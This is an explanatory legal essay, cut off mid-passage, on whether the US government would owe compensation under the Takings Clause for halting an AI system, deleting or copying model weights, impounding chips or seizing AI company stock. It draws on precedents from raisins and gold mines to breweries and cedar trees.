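# Police power, eminent domain and compensation as limits on seizing AI property

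## What must a government do when it takes property, and what could it take from an AI?

A government can take private property against the owner's will, and many constitutions require it to pay for what it takes. It can also ban, close or destroy property that endangers the public, often without paying. In the United States, whether the government must pay depends on the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment and some 150 years of court decisions about land, railways, coal mines and raisins. AI systems are a new kind of property for this law, and courts have so far said little about them.

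Suppose the federal government concludes that a powerful AI system has become dangerous. It first orders the company that runs the system to stop. Federal agents then delete the model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves and that anyone with a copy can use to run it. Finally, an agency freezes the brokerage accounts the system has been trading from. Which of these acts must the government pay for?

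None of them has an obvious answer. Stopping the system looks like closing an unsafe factory, which officials usually do without paying compensation. Deleting the weights destroys something a company may have spent billions to make, but if the weights were dangerous, it may also look like burning infected cattle. The freeze could be a short hold during an investigation or the first step towards keeping the money. Demands for a halt have already reached the courts in another form. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that a group of nonprofits sued five AI developers in November 2026 to block further work on the most advanced models.

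### The twelve words of the clause

The Takings Clause reads: "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation." William Baude and Sarah Leitner recount in the Heritage Foundation's *The Takings Clause* that no state had asked for the clause and that James Madison added it to the Bill of Rights without explaining why. For a century it had little effect, partly because it bound only the federal government. In 1897, however, the Supreme Court held that the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deprive people of property without due process of law, requires states to pay for what they take. California therefore has the same duty to pay as the federal government if it seizes a data centre.

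To explain the clause's purpose, judges usually cite *Armstrong v. United States* (1960). Justia's *Just Compensation*, an annotated guide to the amendment, quotes the key passage, under which the government should not force a few people to bear burdens that in fairness belong to the public as a whole. Deleting a dangerous AI model makes everyone safer, which by this principle is a reason for everyone to share the cost. But the company created the danger, so it's hard to see why in fairness taxpayers should compensate it.

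"Private property" in the Takings Clause covers far more than land. Baude and Leitner list bank accounts, raisins and trade secrets among the things courts have counted as property. The Constitution doesn't define the term, so judges look to state law, traditional property principles and past practice to decide whether the claimant owned anything in the first place.

Most of the litigation is over what counts as "taken." The clearest case is when the government condemns a building and acquires title to it, but a taking doesn't require that formality. Under a Depression-era statute, the Department of Agriculture made raisin growers set aside part of their crop for the government to dispose of, to keep prices stable. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court called this a physical taking and, as Justia reports, held that the duty to pay is the same for movable goods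 as for land. If agents carried off a company's servers to use them, the government would have trouble arguing that *Horne* didn't apply. An order that leaves the servers in place but forbids the company to run a model on them is much harder to classify. Courts can find that a restriction on use is a taking even without a physical seizure, which is called a regulatory taking, but they rarely do.

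"Public use" once suggested that the public had to be able to use the property, as with a road or a canal. Now a public purpose is enough, and judges mostly let legislatures decide what counts as one. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court let a city take private homes and transfer the land to another private party as part of an economic development plan. The Congressional Research Service's *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (2023) suggests that *Kelo* may mark the outer limit of this approach, and many states narrowed their own powers in response to the decision. Even so, a government that took an AI system to protect the public would be well inside that limit, and a company would probably lose if it disputed the purpose.

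"Just compensation" normally means fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller at the time of the taking. It is based on the owner's loss, not the government's gain, and excludes many of the owner's indirect losses. In June 2026, in *Pung v. Isabella County*, the Supreme Court departed from market value for homes sold to recover unpaid taxes, where the owner usually gets only what is left of the sale price after the tax debt is paid. The family's lawyers, in *Pung decided just compensation may not always mean fair market value* (2026), read the ruling as confined to tax sales. They lost the case, so they had little reason to play the ruling down. If they are right, the usual measure still applies when a government condemns property.

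### Four powers, only some of which come with a bill

Eminent domain is a state's power to take private property for public use if it pays compensation. For example, a city can condemn a house to widen a road. The owner can't refuse to sell, and a court sets the price if the two sides can't agree. At the federal level this power belongs to Congress, as Baude and Leitner point out, and only Congress can raise the money to pay. A president who wants to condemn an AI company's data centre needs a statute that allows it.

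The police power is the power of a state to regulate conduct and property to protect public health, safety and welfare. It has little to do with police officers. A health inspector who closes a restaurant because of rats in the kitchen is using it, and the restaurant's owner bears the loss. (Strictly speaking this power belongs to the states. Congress reaches similar results through its other powers, such as the one over interstate commerce.)

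The label a government puts on an order doesn't settle whether it owes compensation. Governments are tempted to describe eminent domain as police power, because using the police power is free. The Ames Foundation's *Takings*, a set of Harvard teaching materials, includes a case in which the city of Newark passed an ordinance limiting the height of buildings and trees within two miles of an airport. A New Jersey court reasoned that the city was acquiring rights over its neighbours' land for the airport's benefit, and had to buy or condemn those rights.

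Requisition is a government's compulsory acquisition of goods, facilities or services, usually in war or an emergency. During the Second World War, the US government seized a commercial laundry and ran it until the war ended. The firm had no other way to serve its customers, so it suspended business. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court required the government to pay for the customers the firm lost as well as for the use of the plant.

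The nearest modern counterpart for AI is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president compel companies to accept particular contracts and prioritize them over other work. Officials used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to increase production of vaccines and ventilators. In February 2026, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), the Pentagon threatened to use it to make Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adapt its model to military needs without safeguards. Lawfare observed that Congress had designed the Act's core powers for steel mills and tank factories, and that they fit a dispute over AI safeguards awkwardly. The dispute also had little to do with price, since a company that has to fill a government order still gets paid for it. Anthropic stood to lose control over how the military used its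 model.

Forfeiture is the loss of property to the state because it was used in, or came from, a violation of the law. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), a woman whose husband had used their jointly owned car in a crime asked for compensation for her share. The Supreme Court refused because a state need not pay for property it has already lawfully acquired under a power other than eminent domain.

That reasoning could decide what happens to the frozen brokerage accounts. If prosecutors prove that the trading profits came from fraud, the government can keep them and pay nothing. If it instead transfers lawful earnings to the Treasury to cover the cost of the emergency, it has taken a bank balance, and the clause fully applies.

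### A price, not a prohibition

The Takings Clause mostly requires the government to pay for property it seizes, rather than preventing the seizure. In *Lingle v. Chevron* (2005), quoted in Mondaq's *Supreme Court Hands Down First of Three Expected Property Rights Rulings*, the Supreme Court explained that the clause presupposes a valid public purpose and requires payment for an "otherwise proper interference amounting to a taking." If officials had no legal authority for an order, or acted arbitrarily, the owner's remedy is to have a court set the order aside, and offering compensation doesn't make the order valid.

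An AI company ordered to delete its weights therefore has two arguments. It can argue that the order is unlawful, because no statute authorises it or because the agency ignored required procedures. If it wins, it keeps the weights. Or it can accept that the order is lawful and argue that it amounts to a taking, which would entitle the company to compensation but would not save the weights.

The takings argument will seldom stop the deletion, because judges don't normally block a lawful taking when the owner can sue for compensation afterwards. The Supreme Court repeated this rule in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) and traced it to the late nineteenth century, when courts began to award compensation after a taking and so had less reason to issue injunctions. The rule helps a government that needs to act within hours, but it depends on the owner having some way to get paid. *AI Regulation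 and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) describes a Massachusetts law that forced tobacco companies to disclose their formulas and gave them no way to claim compensation. A federal appeals court struck down the whole statute.

### How an owner sues after the event

When a government admits that it is taking property, it starts the case itself, which lawyers call direct condemnation. For land, the federal government can take possession as soon as it files a declaration of taking, and the argument about price follows. If a government takes property without admitting it, the owner has to start the case, known as inverse condemnation. The owner must then prove that a taking happened before anyone discusses what the property was worth.

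If an emergency order shut down an AI company, officials would almost certainly present the shutdown as a safety measure that requires no compensation, and the company would have to show that it was owed some.

Owners seeking compensation from the federal government usually sue under the Tucker Act of 1887. Sovereign immunity means nobody can sue the United States without its consent, and the Act gives that consent for certain money claims, including claims based on the Constitution. The Court of Federal Claims hears these cases and can award compensation, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it generally doesn't issue injunctions, so it would be the wrong place to ask for a model to be switched back on. Congress can also require owners to go through an administrative procedure, such as arbitration, before they sue.

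An owner can sue a local government for compensation in an ordinary federal court, and *Knick* let owners go there directly. Rose Mary Knick owned 90 acres in Pennsylvania. Her township passed an ordinance requiring cemeteries to stay open to the public in daylight, and an officer found old grave markers on her land. At the time, she had to seek compensation in state court first, and losing there would usually have barred her federal claim. The Supreme Court abolished that requirement. Chief Justice Roberts compared a government that pays later to a bank robber who gives back the loot but "still robbed the bank." The Court held that an owner has a constitutional claim as soon as a government takes property without paying, whatever procedures exist for paying later.

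On this view, interest generally runs from the date of the taking, so a government that litigates for years over a valuable model adds to its bill. The government also can't cancel the debt by ending the taking. *Knick* relies on *First English*, a 1987 decision that required compensation for the temporary loss of property even after the government had withdrawn the offending rule. So if a six-month shutdown order did amount to a taking, which is far from certain, lifting the order would stop the debt from growing but would not erase it.

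The Supreme Court has not decided whether an owner can sue directly under the Takings Clause when no legislature has provided a way to sue. It had the chance in *Devillier v. Texas* (2024) but sent the case back for decision under a Texas law instead.

### The system, the company and the AI's own money

People who talk about a government "seizing an AI" may have any of three things in mind, and the law treats them differently.

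One thing a government could take is the AI system itself: the weights, the code and the machines that run them. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) notes that such a system is currently the property of the company that made it. The machines are ordinary goods, like the raisins, but the weights are harder to classify. Musser explains that copyright probably doesn't cover them, because a mathematical training process produces them and copyright requires a human author. Patents protect only inventions specific enough to describe in an application. That leaves trade secret law, which protects valuable information for as long as its owner keeps it secret.

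The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets count as private property under the Takings Clause. There is very little case law on what follows from this. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has used the theory to challenge a California law that requires developers to publish summary information about their training data. A federal court refused to block the law in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that the required summaries would reveal any secret, and the company appealed. The ruling leaves open how a court would treat model weights, which are among the most secret things an AI company owns.

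A government could instead take the company by taking its shares. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, gives the simplest example, in which a company has 100 million shares trading at $2 each. The government takes them all, pays the shareholders $200 million and gains control of the company and every model it owns. The clause allows the government to take corporate stock as long as it pays, but Porcaro worries that the payment might fall well short of the $1.4 trillion valuation that Anthropic was seeking when it prepared to sell shares to the public in November 2026.

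Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government take 50% of the stock of AI firms. Somin (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, argues that this would violate the Takings Clause. Given *Lingle*, that objection would lose most of its force if the government paid the shareholders full market value.

The remaining kind is AI-held property, meaning money, computing capacity or other assets that an AI would own in its own name if the law allowed it. So far, it exists only in proposals. The brokerage accounts in the shutdown example belong to the company, or perhaps to a customer, no matter how freely the AI trades from them, so freezing them legally takes nothing from the AI.

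Salib and Goldstein want to change that for the sake of human safety. They argue that an AI able to make contracts and keep what it earns would have more to gain from continuing to trade with people than from attacking them. The argument fails if governments can simply confiscate the earnings, because an AI with no secure claim to them has little reason to prefer trade.

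## When does an order to seize, close or restrict an AI system count as a taking?

US judges use three tests to decide whether a government has taken property. A government that physically appropriates property almost always owes compensation, and one that regulates property until it has no economic value usually does too. For lesser restrictions, judges weigh several factors under *Penn Central*, a 1978 case about a New York railway station, and the owner usually loses. Much of the argument in a takings case is therefore about which test applies.

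### Physical appropriation

In 1971 Jean Loretto bought an apartment building in Manhattan and later found that a cable television company had run a thin cable across the roof and fixed two small boxes there. A New York law required landlords to allow this, normally for a one-time fee of $1. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a permanent physical occupation that the government authorises is a taking, however small the space or good the public reason. The size of the occupation affects only the amount of compensation.

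The raisin case, *Horne*, extended this rule to movable goods. In one season the growers had to hand over 47% of their crop. Marvin Horne and his family refused, and the government charged them about $680,000, which covered the value of the missing raisins and a penalty. The government's best argument was that it could lawfully have limited how many raisins the family sold, which might have cost them just as much. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that the cost might be the same, but a sales limit would have left the family with their raisins, and he answered that the Constitution limits the means the government uses as well as the ends it pursues.

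*Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) concerned a California regulation that let union organisers onto farms to talk to workers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court held by six votes to three that this was a physical taking, because California had taken away the growers' right to keep people out. Applied literally, that reasoning would make the government pay for every visit by a safety inspector, so the majority made exceptions for isolated trespasses, entry that traditional property law already allowed, and reasonable inspections that the government requires in return for a licence or permit. A law that made inspection of data centres a condition of a licence to run large models would probably fit the last exception.

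### Total loss of value

In 1986 David Lucas, a developer, paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina, intending to build houses like those next door. Two years later the state passed a coastal protection law that barred him from building any permanent home there, and a trial court found that the lots had become worthless. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a regulation that leaves land with no economically beneficial use is a taking, even if the state never physically occupies the land, unless nuisance or property law already forbade the restricted uses. The state eventually bought the lots.

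The rule is narrow. An owner whose land loses 95% of its value falls outside it and has to try *Penn Central* instead.

The *Lucas* rule, which generally treats a regulation as a taking if it eliminates all economically beneficial use of land, may not cover AI systems. In his opinion for the majority, Justice Scalia contrasted land with personal property. Because states have traditionally had so much control over commerce, he wrote, an owner of personal property should know that a new regulation might make it worthless, at least if its only productive use is to be sold or manufactured for sale. The Court repeated this contrast in *Horne*, where it concluded that people expect the government to regulate their goods but not to take them away. Model weights are not land, but a company normally earns money by running them rather than selling them, so it could argue that Scalia's statement about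 personal property doesn't apply to them.

Temporary bans also mostly fall outside the rule. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners around Lake Tahoe argued that two moratoria, which had stopped nearly all building for 32 months, had deprived them of all use of their land for that period. The Court refused to treat those 32 months as a separate property interest. Land that an owner can't build on this year still has value, because the owner may be able to build later. Judges therefore have to assess a moratorium under *Penn Central*, although the Court said that one lasting more than a year might deserve special scepticism.

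### The Penn Central balance

New York City designated Grand Central Terminal a landmark in 1967. The station's owner, the Penn Central railway, then agreed to let a developer build an office tower of more than 50 storeys above it for at least $3 million a year in rent. The city's landmarks commission refused permission, and the railway sued, claiming a taking.

It lost by six votes to three. Justice Brennan admitted that the Court had never found a set formula for these cases and had decided them on their facts. He named three factors that had mattered most:

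- the economic impact of the restriction on the owner
- how far it interfered with investment-backed expectations, meaning what the owner could reasonably count on when it put its money in
- the character of the government's act, since a judge will find a taking more readily in something like a physical invasion than in a programme that spreads benefits and burdens across society.

Penn Central could keep running the station as it had for 65 years and earn a reasonable return. It could also transfer some of its unused building rights to nearby sites. The railway wanted the Court to consider only the airspace above the station, where it had lost nearly everything, but the Court compared the loss with the value of the whole site.

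That last step could hurt an AI company badly. If a regulator bans one model, the company will want to treat the model as the whole property. The government will say the company still has its other models, its chips and its customers. No court has decided which comparison is right for AI.

Expectations are also a problem for AI companies, because several of their leaders have said publicly that the technology could be catastrophic and that governments should regulate it. The companies would find it hard to tell a judge that they did not expect regulation, although they could respond that they had expected safety rules and not a ban.

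Few people are happy with this test. The Court has never explained how much weight each factor carries, or what happens when they conflict. Musser calls the meaning of the "character" factor "often mysterious". When the Court declined to hear a Hawaiian land case in 2021, Justice Thomas complained that a know-it-when-you-see-it test is no use if one court sees a taking and another doesn't. The usual defence is that regulations vary too much for anything more precise, and that stricter rules would make ordinary government unaffordable. This defence has some merit, but an agency that had to decide within days whether to shut down a model would have only a rough idea of whether the government would owe billions of dollars as a result.

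### The gold mines that closed in 1942

The closest precedent for a shutdown order comes from the Second World War. In 1941 US officials expected shortages of copper, similar metals and the machinery to mine them. They classed gold mines as nonessential and gave them the lowest priority for equipment. By March 1942 the gold mines whose owners later sued were operating with only the machinery and supplies they already had. Then the copper mines ran out of skilled workers, who had left for the army or better-paid industries. The only large group of skilled miners left was in the gold mines.

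On October 8, 1942, the War Production Board, which controlled the supply of scarce materials, issued Limitation Order L-208. The order required gold mines to stop new development within seven days and, within 60 days, to stop everything except the minimum needed to keep their buildings, equipment and tunnels safe and in repair. The Board exempted small mines and let owners appeal on grounds of hardship. Anyone who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison. The order stayed in force until June 30, 1945.

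The Board never occupied the mines, used their equipment or made the owners sell anything, though for some months the owners needed permission to sell certain machinery.

The first company to sue for compensation lost in the Court of Claims in 1950. The court was more receptive to later suits, in which companies argued in detail that the order was arbitrary. In 1952 Congress waived the time limit for claims, and the court then decided that six companies were entitled to compensation. The government estimated that it might have to pay $30 million to $60 million.

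In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision, and the owners received no compensation. Justice Burton's majority opinion relied heavily on the fact that the government had not occupied, used or taken possession of the mines. He contrasted the case with *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), in which the government had taken over a coal mine during a labour dispute and had to pay.

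The owners also argued that the order made no sense as a war measure. Officials had said they wanted to save materials, but earlier orders had already cut the mines off from new equipment, and the officials mainly wanted the miners to move to copper mining. Few did. Burton agreed that the number was "disappointingly small" but found that officials had considered the order carefully and acted for proper reasons. In a footnote he anticipated *Lingle* by saying that an arbitrary order calls for an injunction, not compensation. He considered the owners' losses incidental to lawful regulation and compared them with those of other people in wartime, many of whom lose their freedom or their lives without compensation.

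Justice Harlan dissented. He pointed out that L-208 was the only order of the war that by its terms made a lawful and productive industry shut down at severe cost. A gold mine has no other profitable use, so the owners had lost all the benefit of their property for as long as the order lasted. The government, meanwhile, had got everything it wanted from the mines, namely "their complete immobilization" and the release of the miners. Harlan saw no practical difference between this and taking possession for a time, and he didn't think the right to compensation should depend on whether officials had gone through the ceremony of "planting the American flag on the mining premises". (Justice Frankfurter also dissented, but only because he wanted the lower court to decide first whether Congress had already promised to pay.)

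Harlan's argument applies easily to AI. A government that orders a company to switch off a model wants to stop the model, not to have it, so it gets everything it wanted once the company complies. On Harlan's view the government should pay for that, while on Burton's view it owes nothing because it has acquired nothing.

In *Lucas*, the Court later accepted part of Harlan's argument, that a total loss can be a taking even if the government never takes possession, but only for land. *Tahoe-Sierra* then excluded most temporary losses from that rule. L-208 was temporary, so a company that relied on Harlan's dissent today would probably still lose.

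The company could try to distinguish the gold mines by pointing out that they were closed during a world war, when the country was rationing nearly everything. The gold was also still in the ground in 1945, whereas an AI model that stands idle for even one year may be obsolete when the order ends. The government would answer that the mine owners lost nearly three years of business and received nothing, even though they had done nothing wrong and nobody had accused their mines of being dangerous. It would argue that a company whose own product is the hazard has less reason to expect payment. The government would probably win with that argument if the halt lasted only a few months.

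### Trade secrets and other intangibles

Judges developed the tests in cases about land and goods, and have had trouble applying them to information. The leading case is still *Monsanto*, the 1984 decision on trade secrets. Monsanto had spent more than $23 million on health and safety data that it had to give to the Environmental Protection Agency in order to sell pesticides. The agency wanted to use the data when it considered competitors' applications, and to publish some of it.

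The result depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, the pesticide statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, and the Court held that breaking this guarantee would be a taking of data submitted in those years. Before 1972 the government had made no such promise, and after 1978 the statute warned applicants what the agency might do with their data, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of secrecy in either period. The Court relied on the expectations factor alone.

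The Court explained in a *Monsanto* footnote that if published data shows a product is harmful and customers stop buying it, the company has lost sales because people know more about the product, not because it has lost a trade secret in the relevant sense. If a safety rule required an AI developer to publish alarming test results, the developer could therefore not claim compensation for the customers it lost.

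Musser suggests that regulators use *Monsanto* as a guide. If developers need a licence and the government never promises to keep their submissions secret, they will find it harder to claim later that it took their secrets. Some scholars think such a licensing scheme defeats the claim altogether. Others object that a government can't make a company give up a constitutional right in exchange for permission to do business. *Horne* gave the objectors some support, because the Court refused to treat selling raisins as a privilege that the government could grant on that condition. But Roberts distinguished raisins, "a healthy snack", from dangerous pesticides, and a government would have little trouble persuading a judge to treat a frontier AI model like the pesticides.

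It's still unclear whether the total-loss rule applies to secrets. Publishing a secret destroys its value as a secret, so forced publication looks like a total loss. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, the Massachusetts tobacco case, one of the two judges in the majority took this view. The other thought the total-loss rule applied only to land and reached the same result under *Penn Central*. Patents have weaker protection. According to Musser, a federal appeals court held in 2006 that patent owners can't bring a takings claim when the government infringes their patents.

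#### xAI's challenge to California

The first important test of these ideas for AI is xAI's suit over California's training-data law, AB 2013. The law requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data that covers at least 12 topics, such as where the data came from, how much there was and whether it included copyrighted or personal material. It took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to models released since 2022. In its motion for an injunction, xAI argued that the law was both an outright appropriation of its trade secrets and a regulatory taking.

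Commentators doubted the claim from the start. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knew of no one who had won a trade secret case on the outright-appropriation theory. (The single judge in *Philip Morris* comes closest.) He also thought a company could tell the public that it filters its data without revealing how. His strongest point for xAI concerned models already on the market. California can argue that a developer accepts disclosure as a condition of doing business in the state, but a developer that released a model in 2023 had no chance to refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic had published their own summaries. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, observed that if California accepts summaries as general as theirs, xAI will have to explain why its own would reveal so much more.

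Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on March 4, 2026. He agreed that xAI could sue because it faced a credible threat of enforcement, and that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets. But xAI had not identified any, and he criticized its "generalized, abstract pleading" (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI conceded in its complaint that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, and never alleged that its own were unique or that its data-cleaning methods were distinctive.

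Bernal's ruling is therefore mainly about what a company must put in its complaint. He didn't need to decide whether forced disclosure of a real AI trade secret would be a taking. On November 18, 2026, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to reverse the ruling. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no published decision as of November 28.

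Even a clear win for California would have little bearing on model weights, because AB 2013 doesn't require anyone to publish them. A company suing over its weights could also easily meet the point on which xAI lost, because weights are particular files on particular machines and the company could show the judge exactly who has access to them.

#### The forced sale of TikTok

In 2024 Congress passed a law to ban the video app TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. TikTok argued, among other things, that the law was a taking because it would completely destroy the US business.

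A federal appeals court in Washington rejected TikTok's takings argument in December 2024 because the law let ByteDance sell the app, and a business that its owner can sell still has value. TikTok replied that a sale was impractical, largely because China restricted the export of the app's recommendation algorithm. The judges answered that the Chinese government, not Congress, had created this obstacle. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 but considered only freedom of speech, so it left the appeals court's takings ruling in place.

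A government could use the same approach on an AI company by ordering the owner of a dangerous model to sell it to an approved buyer or switch it off. The option to sell would weaken a claim for total loss. That argument would be much less convincing if the order left only one possible buyer, or so little time that any buyer could set the price.

### Taking half the stock

Senator Sanders published his bill for a public stake in AI companies on June 18, 2026. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time tax in stock, giving the government half of each company. A sovereign wealth fund would hold the shares, pay dividends to the public and spend money on things like health care and housing. Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled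 Congress.

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that the tax is justified because AI companies built their products from humanity's collective knowledge. He also wants public control. His office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, describes a new commission to manage the fund and says that Americans must be able to slow AI down.

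Somin thinks that calling a seizure of stock a tax doesn't exempt it from the Takings Clause. Stock is private property, he argues, and taking half of it is no more acceptable than taking half of someone's house. He cites *Loretto*, which found a taking even though the owner lost only a small part of a roof. He also notes that the seizure is meant to give the government control, which an ordinary tax on income or property doesn't do. If Congress could avoid the Takings Clause by calling a seizure a tax, it could take over a house by demanding a tax payable in rights to use the land.

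The best reply is that taxes aren't takings, which the Supreme Court has called beyond dispute. Congress can tax companies heavily without compensating them. If it demanded cash equal to half of a company's value, the company might have to sell new shares to raise the money, leaving existing shareholders with a much smaller part of the business. Taking the shares directly has a similar effect, but the company doesn't have to sell them in a hurry at a low price. If the company pays with newly issued stock, no one has to surrender a particular share certificate.

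This is a serious argument, but *Horne* weighs heavily against it. In that case the government made almost the same argument about raisins, that it could have achieved the same economic result by lawful means, and lost because it had chosen to take the raisins. A bill that required cash and let companies offer stock instead would be easier to defend against a takings claim, but it might count as a "direct" tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. That would be close to unworkable here, and the Supreme Court has not settled whether a tax on wealth is direct. For the bill as Sanders describes it, Somin's takings argument is stronger.

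### Five orders against an AI company

The table applies the three tests to five things a government might do in an AI emergency. It leaves aside for now any special defence based on danger, war or a breach of the law.

| Order | Most relevant precedent | Is it a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Impound the chips | *Horne* | Clearly yes, if the government keeps or uses them |
| Halt the model for some months | *Central Eureka*, *Tahoe-Sierra* | Almost certainly not |
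| Ban the model for good | *Lucas*, *Penn Central* | Contested; the government has the edge |
| Copy the weights for government use | *Monsanto* | Contested; the company has the edge |
| Delete the weights | *Horne*, *Lucas* | Contested; the company has the edge |

Chips are the easy case because they are goods, and a government that puts them in its own warehouse has appropriated them. But whether the seizure counts as a taking can depend on its purpose. In *AmeriSource v. United States* (2008), prosecutors seized about $150,000 worth of medicines as evidence against another company and kept them until they had expired. The innocent owner received no compensation, because a federal appeals court held that officials who seize evidence are using the police power. Chips also lose value quickly, and their owner could go uncompensated too if prosecutors held them for a long investigation.

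A short halt is fairly clearly not a taking, because the company keeps its weights, machines and staff and can start again when the order ends. The company's claim gets stronger the longer the halt lasts, especially if competitors are free to keep operating. If officials kept renewing the order, a judge might eventually see it as a permanent ban.

A permanent ban brings the company's case closer to *Lucas*, but Scalia's remark about personal property and *Andrus v. Allard* (1979) both weigh against its claim. *Allard* concerned a federal ban on selling eagle feathers, including feathers that traders had acquired legally before the ban. The traders could still keep their stock, give it away or charge people to look at it, and the Supreme Court found no taking. A company with a banned model might still be able to study it, use it to build a safer one or license it abroad. If the order forbade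 all of that, and the model was all the company had, its claim would be much stronger.

Copying a model's weights is harder to classify because the company still has the original, so the government would say that it has taken nothing away. But the value of a trade secret lies in the owner's power to decide who may use it, and in *Monsanto* the Court found a taking even though Monsanto still had its data. The company's claim would be strongest if the government passed the weights to a competitor or ran them in place of a service it had been paying for. It would be weaker if officials only tested the copy for dangerous abilities and then erased it, which looks more like an inspection. A federal statute provides for payment when the government uses a patented invention or a copyrighted work without permission, but it doesn't mention trade secrets.

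Deletion is the most severe outcome for the company, because once agents wipe every copy, nothing is left to run, study or sell. It also gives the government the least, so the government might argue that it hasn't "taken" something it never acquired. The Supreme Court rejected that kind of argument in *Pumpelly v. Green Bay Co.* (1871), after a dam had permanently flooded a man's land. The Court thought it would be absurd to let a government avoid paying by destroying property instead of acquiring it. A company could make the same point about its weights. The government's stronger defence would be that the weights were dangerous and that nobody is entitled to payment for the loss of a public hazard.

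## Can a state ban or destroy dangerous property without paying?

A US state can usually ban dangerous property without paying the owner, and can sometimes destroy it too. Courts developed this exception to the compensation requirement in cases about breweries, brickyards and trees, and a government that deleted an AI company's weights as a public hazard would rely on it. In 1992 the Supreme Court narrowed the exception for owners who lose all economic use of their property, and scholars still disagree about what justifies it.

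### A brewery in Kansas

Peter Mugler built a brewery in Salina, Kansas, in 1877 for $10,000. Three years later the state's voters amended its constitution to forbid making or selling alcohol, except for medical, scientific and mechanical purposes. Mugler kept brewing, and a court convicted and fined him. Both sides in the case agreed that the building was worth at most $2,500 for anything other than making beer.

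Teaching materials from Oxford University Press describe a suit by another Kansas brewer, Walruff, in which a federal judge held that a state could not prohibit a lawful business without paying compensation. About a year later, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887) that Kansas owed the brewers nothing.

Justice John Marshall Harlan, whose grandson of the same name wrote the dissent in the gold mine case, wrote the main opinion. He reasoned that everyone owns property on the implied condition that they won't use it to injure the community, so a ban on a harmful use takes away nothing the owner was entitled to. Brewing was legal in 1877, but Kansas had never promised not to change the law, and no legislature can bargain away its power to protect public health. Harlan also distinguished *Pumpelly*, the case of the flooded land, because Mugler still had his building and could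 sell it or put it to any lawful use.

Harlan did say that judges should strike down a law that claims to protect safety but has no "real or substantial relation" to it. He still left it to the legislature to decide whether beer was harmful, and even whether people could brew it for themselves.

A companion case concerned an 1885 Kansas statute that required sheriffs to close any place that made or sold illegal liquor and to destroy the liquor, bottles, glasses and other equipment. Justice Field objected that if the trouble lies in how someone uses a building, the remedy is to stop that use and leave the building standing. The majority upheld the statute but pointed out that it applied only to places that kept operating after the ban, so a brewer who had closed on time would have kept his equipment.

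An AI company could cite both opinions. If it obeyed a shutdown order and locked its weights away, it would resemble a brewer who had closed on time. To justify deleting the weights, the government would have to argue that they were dangerous even in storage.

### Bricks and cedar trees

J. C. Hadacheck bought eight acres outside Los Angeles, far from any houses, because the land had a bed of good clay. He put up kilns and made bricks there for seven years. The city then grew and annexed the area. It banned brickmaking there after neighbours complained that smoke and dust from the kilns were making them ill. LexPlug's *Hadacheck v. Sebastian*, a case summary, puts the value of the land at $800,000 for making bricks and $60,000 for anything else.

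In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a brickyard owner who had challenged a city's ban on brickmaking. The Court accepted that a brickyard is not a nuisance everywhere, but held that a city can treat it as one in a particular place, and that having arrived first gives the owner no permanent right to stay in business. The decision is best known for its remark that "there must be progress", and that private interests have to yield to it. The ban covered only brickmaking, so Hadacheck could still dig up his clay and take it elsewhere, although he said that this would cost too much. The Court left open whether a ban on digging would have been constitutional.

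A harder case arose in Virginia over cedar rust, a fungus that lives alternately on red cedars and apple trees. It does cedars almost no harm but damages apples badly. It can't spread from one apple tree to another, so growers could protect an orchard by removing the cedars around it, and at the time nothing else worked reliably. A 1914 state law declared cedars a public nuisance if they could spread the rust to nearby orchards. If ten landowners asked for an investigation and the state entomologist found rust in the area, he could order every cedar within two miles of an orchard cut down, including trees that showed no sign of the fungus.

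Casper Miller, a doctor, owned about 200 cedars along the drive to his house. *The Law and Economics of Cedar-Apple Rust* (Fischel, 2004) reports that the Miller family put the loss to their property at $5,000 to $7,000. They received $100 for the cost of felling the trees and kept the wood. Miller had voted for the law during his one term in the state legislature, where it passed by 88 votes to none.

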